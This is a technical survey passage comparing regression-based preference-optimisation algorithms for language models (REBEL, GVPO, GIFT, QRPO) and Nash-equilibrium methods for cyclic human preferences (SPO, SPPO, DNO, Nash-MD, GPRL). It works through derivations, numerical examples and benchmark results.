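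Minimising the squared difference between h_θ(x,y) and r(x,y) one response at a time fails because it ignores the constant β log Z(x). In the example, implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 would require probabilities of 1.85, 0.83, 0.46 and 0.17, which sum to 3.30, the value of Z, instead of 1. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this constant. REBEL subtracts the values for a second response, GVPO subtracts the group average, GIFT standardises values across the group, and QRPO transforms the reward so that Z is known.

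### Regressing the difference between two rewards

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same cancellation as DPO. But instead of passing the difference in implicit rewards through the Bradley–Terry formula, they regress it on the difference in actual rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\big(h_\theta(x,y)-h_\theta(x,y')\big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

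The reference is π_t, the policy at the start of the current round. In each round, the policy generates pairs of responses, a reward model scores them, and an ordinary optimiser minimises the squared loss, without a critic or clipping. The resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round.

The update for one pair is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}=2\beta\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)-\big(h_\theta(x,y)-h_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big]\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big]$$

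With β = 0.5, the weight on the gradients for y₁ and y₄ starts at 1.2 and reaches zero when the log-probability gap is 2.4, its value under π*. The weight starts at 0.4 for y₁ and y₂, and at 0.01 for two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.99. With DPO, it would start at 0.25 for all three pairs.

The finite target also solves the problem of deterministic labels, because REBEL stops widening the gap at 2.4 even if y₁ always wins. IPO also has a finite target, but uses the same one for every pair. It trains the winner's implicit reward to exceed the loser's by 0.5, regardless of how much their actual rewards differ.

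### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

Suppose that the regression fits perfectly for every pair of responses. Holding y′ fixed then shows that β log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equals r(x,y) plus something that doesn't depend on y. Exponentiating gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is a step of mirror descent, a classical optimisation method, with step length measured by KL divergence. Exact mirror descent never lowers the average reward between rounds. After T rounds, its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/T, and this bound grows only logarithmically with the number of possible responses. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.425 to 0.74 in the first round and to 0.90 in the second.

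A language model can't set each response's probability separately, because all of them depend on the same parameters. Equal-sized changes to two parameters may have very different effects on the policy's behaviour. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution. It multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the log probabilities are to the parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, that matrix would have seven billion rows and columns.

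Gao and colleagues show that REBEL is closely related to the natural policy gradient. Replacing the log ratio in REBEL's loss with its linear approximation in the parameters turns the problem into ordinary least squares, and the solution is the natural policy gradient update. The natural policy gradient therefore amounts to one approximate step on REBEL's regression problem. REBEL instead runs a standard optimiser on the loss, so it never has to build the Fisher information matrix. With a finite batch, the other response in each pair also serves as a baseline, which reduces the noise in the gradient much as a critic or a group average would.

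### What REBEL's guarantee needs

Perfect fits don't happen, so Gao and colleagues also prove a result that allows for errors. They assume that in every round the regression has an average squared error of at most ε on pairs like those it trained on. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a base distribution μ, which can be an existing dataset or the current policy again. Now pick any policy π_c to compare with, and let C be the largest value of π_c(y|x)/μ(y|x). C measures coverage, and it is large if π_c often gives responses that μ rarely produces. After T rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an average reward that falls short of π_c's by no more than

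$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}+\sqrt{10\,C\,\varepsilon}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses and A is a bound on the size of the fitted advantages.

More rounds shrink only the left-hand term, so the right-hand term sets a floor, which depends on how well the samples cover good behaviour. If the four example responses are equally likely under μ, then C = 4 for a policy that always gives y₁. Sampling five responses and keeping the best raises the probability of y₁ to 0.76 and lowers C to 1.3. This is one argument for building pairs from the best and worst of several samples. When good responses are rare, ε must be much smaller to reach the same floor. If μ produces the correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000 for a policy that always gives it, and ε has to be below one in ten million to bring the floor under 0.1.

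The left-hand term is also loose, because the proof assumes that the starting policy is uniform over all responses, which no pretrained model is. For 53-token summaries, the length in the REBEL experiments, and a vocabulary of 128,000, ln|𝒴| is about 623. With A = 1, it would take about 250,000 rounds to bring the term below 0.1. The same proof works for other starting policies, with the KL divergence of π_c from the starting policy in place of ln|𝒴|. For the one-in-10,000 answer, this divergence is 9.2, and the term would fall below 0.1 after about 3,700 rounds. The theorem is more useful for identifying what matters (the fit, the coverage and the number of rounds) than for predicting how well a particular run will go.

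Gao and colleagues expect ε to be small because the regression fits the policy network itself, and transformers are flexible. In the simplest case, where the log probabilities and the reward are both linear in the same d features, the error is typically proportional to d divided by the number of pairs.

### From pairs to whole groups

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, remove Z from a group of any size. Their starting point is that most post-training updates have the form Σ wᵢ∇log π_θ(yᵢ|x), a weighted sum over the sampled responses. If the weights for a prompt sum to zero, any constant that the whole group shares drops out:

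$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,\big(h_i+\beta\log Z(x)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,h_i$$

Group variance policy optimisation (GVPO) therefore uses the weights

$$w_i=(r_i-\bar r)-(h_i-\bar h)$$

where the bars denote group averages. The update is the negative gradient of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{G}(d_i-\bar d)^2,\qquad d_i=h_i-r_i$$

which is proportional to the variance, within the group, of the difference between implicit and actual reward.

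At the start of training in the example, all implicit rewards are zero and the weights are 0.575, 0.175, −0.125 and −0.625. These are GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. As the policy moves, GVPO subtracts the progress already made from these weights. At π*, every dᵢ equals −0.60 and all four weights are zero. In GRPO, y₁ keeps a positive advantage as long as the group contains a worse response, and only the KL term limits how far y₁'s probability rises.

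GVPO turns out to be REBEL applied to every pair in the group. REBEL's loss on a pair is (dᵢ − dⱼ)², and for any G numbers

$$\sum_{i<j}(d_i-d_j)^2=G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(d_i-\bar d)^2=2G\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GVPO}}$$

In the example, the six squared differences at the start sum to 3.07, and the GVPO loss is one eighth of that, 0.384. GVPO and REBEL therefore have the same optimum when they use the same reference. With a group of 16 responses, GVPO gets the information from all 120 pairs by computing 16 deviations from a mean. Zhang and colleagues compare GVPO with GRPO and seven other policy-gradient methods on mathematics, and GVPO had the highest average. They do not compare it with REBEL.

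Expanding the square in the GVPO loss gives a reward term, the variance of log π_θ, and the covariance of log π_θ with log π_ref. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the variance or the covariance, the model wrote incoherent text and scored zero on every benchmark. Without the variance, the loss is linear in the log probabilities and has no minimum, which may explain the first failure. Removing the covariance makes the target proportional to exp(r/β), with no reference policy in it, so a meaningless string should be as probable as a fluent answer with the same reward. This could explain the second failure. Removing both terms leaves an unclipped policy gradient with a group baseline, which learned at first but diverged about a tenth of the way through training.

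### The unique optimum and the sampling distribution

The main theorem in *GVPO++* is that π* is the only policy that minimises the expected loss. Under π*, the difference between implicit and actual reward is the same for every response, so its variance is zero and the loss is as low as it can be. Conversely, if the variance is zero, then log π_θ and log π* differ by a constant across responses. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the constant must be zero.

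The theorem holds for responses sampled from any distribution that gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce, so they don't need to come from the policy in training or even from the reference. Changing the distribution changes how much each error counts, but a policy with no errors stays optimal. This is why GVPO needs no importance ratio. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed stored responses from earlier in training with new ones, and accuracy changed little when they varied the proportions.

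Without the support condition, the optimum is no longer unique. Suppose the sampler never produces y₄. The loss fixes the ratios among the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ but doesn't constrain the probability of y₄. A policy that produces y₄ 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% among the other three in the right ratios has a loss of zero.

Zhang and colleagues call the condition mild because a language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability. That is true of the full distribution, but the common practice of cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling would violate the condition. A positive probability can also be too small to matter in practice. The theorem covers a response with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, but a training run will almost certainly never sample it. Gao and colleagues' coefficient C accounts for how small the probability is, whereas the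 support condition only requires that it not be zero.

They also present uniqueness as an advantage over DPO, whose loss can have several minimisers. With a finite set of responses, GVPO has the same problem, as the y₄ example shows. With full coverage and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum is also unique. Regression's advantage is that it doesn't need noisy labels to converge to the right solution.

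### What a moving reference does to the penalty

In practice, both REBEL and GVPO usually take the previous policy as the reference. If each round reaches its optimum, then round t satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z_{t-1}(x)$$

Adding up n rounds, the intermediate policies cancel:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_n(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=n\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log Z_{t-1}(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

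This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, with a 98% probability of y₁.

Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since β keeps each update stable while the policy gains room to improve. But β then no longer sets how far the final policy may move from the starting model. They trained with β = 0.1, and after a hundred rounds, each solved exactly, the effective penalty would be 0.001. Such a weak penalty does little harm if the reward is correct, but if the reward contains an error, nothing in the objective except the number of rounds limits how far the policy can exploit it.

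For summarisation, Gao and colleagues also subtracted γ log(π_t/π_0) from the reward, with γ = 0.05, to penalise drift from the original model in every round. Working through the recursion shows that, with exact rounds, log(π_t/π_0) no longer grows without limit but settles at r/γ plus a constant, which is the KL-regularised optimum for a fixed penalty of 0.05. γ therefore sets the optimum, while β affects only how fast the policy approaches it. Gao and colleagues used β = 1, so each exact round would close 5% of the remaining distance.

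### Normalised implicit rewards

Wang (2025), in *GIFT*, subtracts the group mean and also divides by the group's standard deviation, and does this to the actual and implicit rewards alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GIFT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(A-\hat A)^2\big],\qquad \hat A=\frac{\ell-\mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)},\quad \ell=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A is GRPO's advantage, and Â is the same quantity for the implicit reward. Subtracting the mean removes β log Z, as in GVPO. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes β, because multiplying every ℓ by β multiplies their standard deviation by β. Developers therefore have one fewer setting to tune. In Wang's tests, GIFT converged faster than GRPO.

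Without β, however, the loss no longer has a unique minimiser. Wang proves that the KL-regularised optimum for every β > 0 has a loss of zero. In the example, the policy that gives y₁ 56% of the time and the one that gives it 98% of the time have the same loss. Wang describes β as adapting to each prompt, with a value of std(r)/std(ℓ) under the final policy, but that ratio only measures which β the final policy corresponds to. Wang acknowledges as a limitation that the theorem doesn't determine which of these optima training will reach. Presumably the learning rate and the number of updates matter, and they then set the trade-off in place of β, without anyone having chosen it.

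Normalisation also discards the size of the reward differences, which regression was supposed to use. In a group of two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the rewards, but a prompt whose responses barely differ in reward still counts as much as one whose responses differ greatly.

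The gradient has an odd feature too. Online DPO and GVPO treat the sampled responses as fixed data, whereas Wang also differentiates through the sampling. Each response's log probability then gets the weight

$$\frac{2(A-\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}-(A-\hat A)^2$$

The squared term makes badly fitted responses less likely, whether they are good or bad. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is correct, so its advantage is 3.87, and its implicit advantage is zero. Its weight is negative whenever std(ℓ) exceeds 0.52, which would make the only correct answer less probable. An implementation that backpropagates through the loss on fixed samples omits this term and avoids the problem.

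### Turning rewards into quantiles

REBEL, GVPO and GIFT all compare responses with one another. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, return to the one-response regression and calculate Z instead. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. When β is small, rare high rewards dominate the average, which makes estimating it from samples impractical. Matrenok et al. calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1.

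Their solution is to replace the reward by its quantile, which is the share of reference responses that score no higher:

$$r_q(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big)$$

If the rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model and the prompt. The average is then a simple integral:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

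and quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Every response now has its own target. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the first update makes a response more likely if it beats at least 77% of reference responses and less likely otherwise. Two excellent responses can both gain probability, whereas a loss on their difference would push one of them down. Matrenok and colleagues also show that the optimal policy is close to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference and keeping the best, or 11 responses at β = 0.1.

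The table shows the cost in the four-response example, with β = 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Optimal probability | Quantile | Optimal probability with quantiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| y₂ | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| y₃ | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| y₄ | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The gaps between the rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, but the gaps between the quantiles are all 0.25. If y₂'s reward were 0.99, the original objective would give it a probability of 0.42, almost the same as y₁'s. With quantiles, y₂'s probability would stay at 0.28. QRPO's numerical target is a rank within the reference policy's responses, so it doesn't preserve the size of the original reward.

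The example also shows why the formula needs continuous rewards. With only four possible values, the true Z is 4.06 but the formula gives 3.19, so the target probabilities would sum to 1.27 instead of 1. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate value of Z for rewards with few levels. With a right-or-wrong checker, though, the quantile rewards also depend on how often the reference policy solves the problem. If it does so with probability p, a correct answer has a quantile of 1 and an incorrect one has 1 − p, so the difference between them is only p. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves a problem 99% of the time if the reference solves it half the time, but only 1.1% of the time if the reference solves it 1% of the time.

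Developers can apply a function f to the quantile, for example to stretch the top of the scale, and Z then becomes the integral of exp(f(t)/β). Recovering the original spacing would require a different f for each prompt, which would make Z as hard to calculate as it was at the start.

### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each algorithm. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log probability per token and has no reference policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and the average pass rate on LeetCode problems for programming. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

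| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | REBEL | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 30.2% | 26.1% | 22.3% |

On LeetCode the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, and the model's pass rate was 20.9% before this training. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to its direct use of the pass rate, which the other methods use only through comparisons. The error ranges for QRPO and DPO (±1.0 and ±1.4) do not quite overlap. But REBEL uses the differences between pass rates, and it did worse than DPO, which uses only their order. REBEL also did not clearly beat DPO in any of the chat comparisons. The results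 are therefore good evidence for QRPO as an algorithm, but poor evidence that its lead comes from using the size of the reward.

A further complication with the chat results is that QRPO estimates each quantile from a few reference responses, and it used just one for the models trained on Magpie-Air. With one reference, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 if it didn't, so the models were in effect trained on wins and losses. On UltraFeedback it used three references, which allow four possible values.

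All these experiments were offline. In the chat runs, the models trained either on responses that came with the dataset or on responses that the starting model had generated once, before training. Matrenok and colleagues leave online training and a comparison with GRPO as open questions. The offline setup also affects REBEL's scores, because they ran it as a single fit to a fixed reference, while Gao and colleagues designed it to run in repeated rounds. Online training might suit QRPO less well, because once the policy is much better than the reference, nearly all its responses have a quantile close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference, but each update would require new reference responses and scores.

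### How far the guarantees reach

The exact results for all four methods assume a policy that fits its targets perfectly, and real runs can be far from that. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for chat, they set η, which is 1/β, to a million in the first round. The target for a reward difference of 0.01 is then a log-probability gap of 10,000, which one pass over the data would hardly produce. With β this small, the implicit rewards barely affect the loss, and the update is close to a plain policy gradient on reward differences. This version of REBEL beat DPO on the same pairs, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% against 44.9%. That supports weighting pairs by their reward difference, but it can't show that solving the regression works, because training almost certainly didn't solve it.

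Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test by also using GVPO for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's, so there is no reward model to introduce errors, and the unique optimum is the teacher. They tried a family of losses that correct for response length to different degrees, all with the teacher as their exact optimum. The choice of loss still mattered a good deal, and models trained with little or no correction generally did worse. Losses with the same optimum can evidently give different results when training stops well short of it.

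A perfect fit doesn't help either if the reward is wrong, and a small β magnifies errors in the reward. An error of 0.2 multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by 1.5 when β is 0.5, but by 7.4 when β is 0.1. In the example, suppose the reward model gives y₄, the worst response, a reward of 1.3 instead of −0.2. The regression optimum at β = 0.5 then produces y₄ 52% of the time. With a reward of 4.0, it would produce y₄ more than 99% of the time.

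The weakness of quantiles is an advantage here, because y₄'s quantile can't exceed 1 however large the error is, and QRPO's optimum would produce y₄ 46% of the time. Whether the size of a reward is worth fitting therefore depends on how much one trusts the scores. A test suite's pass rate means the same thing for every program, but a reward model's scores are estimates from people's comparisons. If those people's preferences are cyclic, there are no correct scores for regression to fit.

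## The case for learning from preferences without a single reward score

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference means a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A's reward would have to be 0.85 higher than B's, B's 0.85 higher than C's, and C's 0.85 higher than A's, which is impossible.

If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. The best fit must match each response's average win rate in the data. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one of the other responses and 30% with the other, which averages to 50%, and equal rewards reproduce that average. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and captures none of the three preferences.

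If the pairs don't appear equally often, the fitted rewards depend on which policy generated the responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any preferences that Bradley–Terry can't represent. For example, suppose a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C does well on this policy's samples because it is often compared with A, and the best-fitting rewards are about 0.2 for C, 0 for A and −0.2 for B. With this policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum gives C 78% of the time. A policy that always gives B would beat that optimum 61% of the time, and a reward model trained on the optimum's samples would give B the highest reward.

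A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three responses A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### The policy that no rival beats

One remedy is to drop the reward and look for a policy whose responses hold up against those of any other policy. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′. The goal is then

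$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this solution the minimax winner, a term from voting theory. Such a policy always exists if the players can randomise. If a reward explains the preferences, the policy that maximises that reward is a minimax winner.

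In the 70% cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy gives to A, B and C. The win rates of the three responses against it are

$$P(A\succ\pi)=0.5+0.2(b-c),\quad P(B\succ\pi)=0.5+0.2(c-a),\quad P(C\succ\pi)=0.5+0.2(a-b)$$

These win rates are all at most one half only if b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so a, b and c must each equal one third. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time, but no rival beats the equal mixture more than half the time.

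Munos and colleagues add the familiar KL penalty to this game. In their regularised version, each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give a formula for it, which also describes the point where online IPO settles. The formula uses a response's win rate against the policy in place of its reward, so the policy appears on both sides. With β = 0.1 and the earlier reference policy of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, the equilibrium is about 40% A, 24% B and 36% C. This equilibrium policy loses to its best rival 53% of the time, compared with 61% for the policy trained on Bradley–Terry rewards.

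### Turning win rates into rewards

No one can calculate this equilibrium directly for a language model, so the algorithms approach it in rounds. A typical round has four steps.

1. The current policy π_t generates several responses to a prompt.
2. A preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer, compares them.
3. The average of a response's results estimates its win rate P(y ≻ π_t), which becomes its reward.
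4. The policy raises the probability of responses with high win rates.

With exact win rates and a perfect update, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}$$

where η is a step size. It is the mirror-descent step that REBEL approximates, with η in place of 1/β, except that the reward changes from round to round.

Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), can make this update with any reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO. Earlier methods for such games trained two policies against each other, which is unstable and needs memory for both. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and use the same update would stay identical.

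The experiments with SPO used simple choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. In one test, the combined preferences of three groups of people over three options formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for many different group sizes, whereas training on a reward model typically produced a policy that always chose the same option. SPO did less well when some preferences were flipped at random. It matched the reward model on some tasks but was noticeably worse on others, perhaps because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

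Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a version for language models, which they call SPPO to distinguish it from SPO. It replaces reinforcement learning with a regression on each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

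Responses that win more than half their comparisons gain probability and the others lose it. The exact target would subtract log Z(x) instead of η/2, but η/2 is often a good approximation. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so log Z(x) is at least η/2, and it stays close to η/2 when win rates don't vary much. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, Bradley–Terry preferences give win rates of 0.63, 0.54, 0.47 and 0.35 under the reference policy. With η = 2, log Z(x) is 1.02 and η/2 is 1.

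Wu and colleagues see the separate target for each response as an advantage over DPO and IPO, which control only the gap between two responses and can let the winner's probability fall. Using PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO brought a Mistral 7B model to a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a Llama 3 8B model to 38.8%, without any responses or labels from a stronger language model. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's margin, the distance of the win rate from one half, is poorly calibrated, and adjusts it based on how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

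*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) returns to pairs of responses, where Z cancels. In the theoretical version of DNO, the target for a pair is the difference between the two responses' win rates, and the loss is DPO's with a soft label, σ(win-rate difference).

In the practical version, GPT-4 instead scores several of the policy's responses along with one of its own. The algorithm keeps only pairs with a large gap in score and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss. Single scores can't represent cyclic preferences, so the practical algorithm loses the feature that motivated it. It still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 7% to 33%.

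Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently re-implemented practical DNO and point out that it doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees. Practical DNO raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. These were single runs, and GPT-4o supplied the training scores and the teacher's responses and also judged the final comparison. In separate runs, leaving out the teacher's responses lowered the win rate by at least six points. Varying the number of the policy's own responses from one to seven per prompt changed it by at most 2.1 points, with no trend. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains come from estimating win rates against the policy's own responses, because those estimates should improve with more samples.

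### Convergence of the average and of the last policy

The theoretical guarantees for SPO, SPPO and DNO concern the average of the policies from all rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect updates and a suitably small step size, the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. To use the average, developers would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. In practice they keep a single version, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

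The difference matters in the 70% cycle. The table follows the exact update from the 50/25/25 policy with η = 10.

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 6 | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| 8 | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |

The policy shifts towards whichever response beats its current most likely one, and moves further from the equal mixture. Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update of DNO produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time, which they call monotonic improvement. This holds in every round here too, even though A is again the policy's most likely response after eight rounds. When preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat its previous version without getting better overall.

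Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the last policy converges. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference:

$$\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_t\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}\propto\tilde\pi_t\,e^{\eta_t P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

Each update starts from the blend and competes against it, which pulls the policy back towards the reference and reduces the circling. With shrinking step sizes, the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). For β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds, though actual convergence may be faster.

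The proof also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption and proves that the last policy converges under a simple self-play policy gradient. Because the analysis suggests that this method may be unstable, the paper adds a stabilising term and calls the practical version Nash Prox.

For a language model, Munos and colleagues turn Nash-MD into a policy gradient. The policy writes y, the blend writes y′, and the weight on the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) is

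$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Munos and colleagues tested several blends on summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. A blend with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat pure self-play 59% of the time and a policy trained only against the starting model 84% of the time. It also beat a policy trained on a reward model 60% of the time, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

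### General preference models in group training

The general preference model is a compromise between a reward model and a preference model like PairRM, which has to process every pair of responses. It processes each response once and gives it a position in one or more planes. In each plane, the score of one response over another is the signed area of the parallelogram spanned by their position vectors. The total score is a weighted sum of these areas, and the logistic function σ turns it into a preference probability.

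A single plane is enough to represent a preference cycle. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each scores 0.87 over the next, and a weight of 0.98 turns these scores into the 70% preferences of the example.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) puts this model inside a GRPO-style algorithm called GPRL. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. In each of three planes, the algorithm averages a response's scores against the other seven and normalises the result within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. It then adds the normalised scores from the three planes, using prompt-specific weights, and uses the total as the advantage in GRPO's clipped objective.

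Normalising each plane separately is meant to stop any one aspect of quality, such as length, from dominating. A controller also tracks each plane's share of the variation in scores. If one plane's share grows well beyond its initial level, it lowers that plane's weight and raises β.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with several algorithms and two kinds of 8-billion-parameter judge, both trained on the same preference data. GPO is an iterative method similar to SPPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

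| Algorithm | Bradley–Terry reward model | General preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GRPO (left), GPRL (right) | 41.9% | 56.5% |

GPRL has a large lead and also came first on the three other benchmarks in the comparison. But the ability to represent cycles evidently didn't help by itself, since SPPO and GPO did worse with the general preference model than with the reward model, including with 2-billion-parameter judges.

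The ablations suggest that GPRL's gain comes mainly from keeping aspects of quality separate. With one plane, which can already represent a cycle, GPRL scored 44.2%, not far above GRPO. Two planes gave 51.9% and three gave 56.5%. Pooling the normalisation across planes cut the score to 52.3%, and turning off the controller lowered the score by 3.7 points. Normalising each plane separately also means the advantage is no longer a response's win rate, so GPRL doesn't optimise for the Nash equilibrium.

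The lead may well be smaller in other settings. All the main results come from one starting model and one automated judge, and Umer and colleagues compared the methods at the third epoch, after GRPO had passed its peak.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary pairwise judge but uses it sparingly. The method splits each group into random pairs, and the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. A response earns a positive reward only if it wins both times, and the algorithm discards pairs with inconsistent verdicts. Among winners, shorter responses earn more. A second reward favours responses that differ in meaning from others in the group. Cao and colleagues report that models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters role-play better with this method than with PPO or GRPO.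 That comparison uses both rewards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging.

### How often preferences are cyclic

The case for a Nash objective is much stronger if cycles are common, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence that they are. Wu and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which some people's choices formed loops, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that whether people have cyclic preferences is a long-standing question. Tsai and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cycles are very likely under one model of random preferences, but this does not establish how often real annotators produce them.

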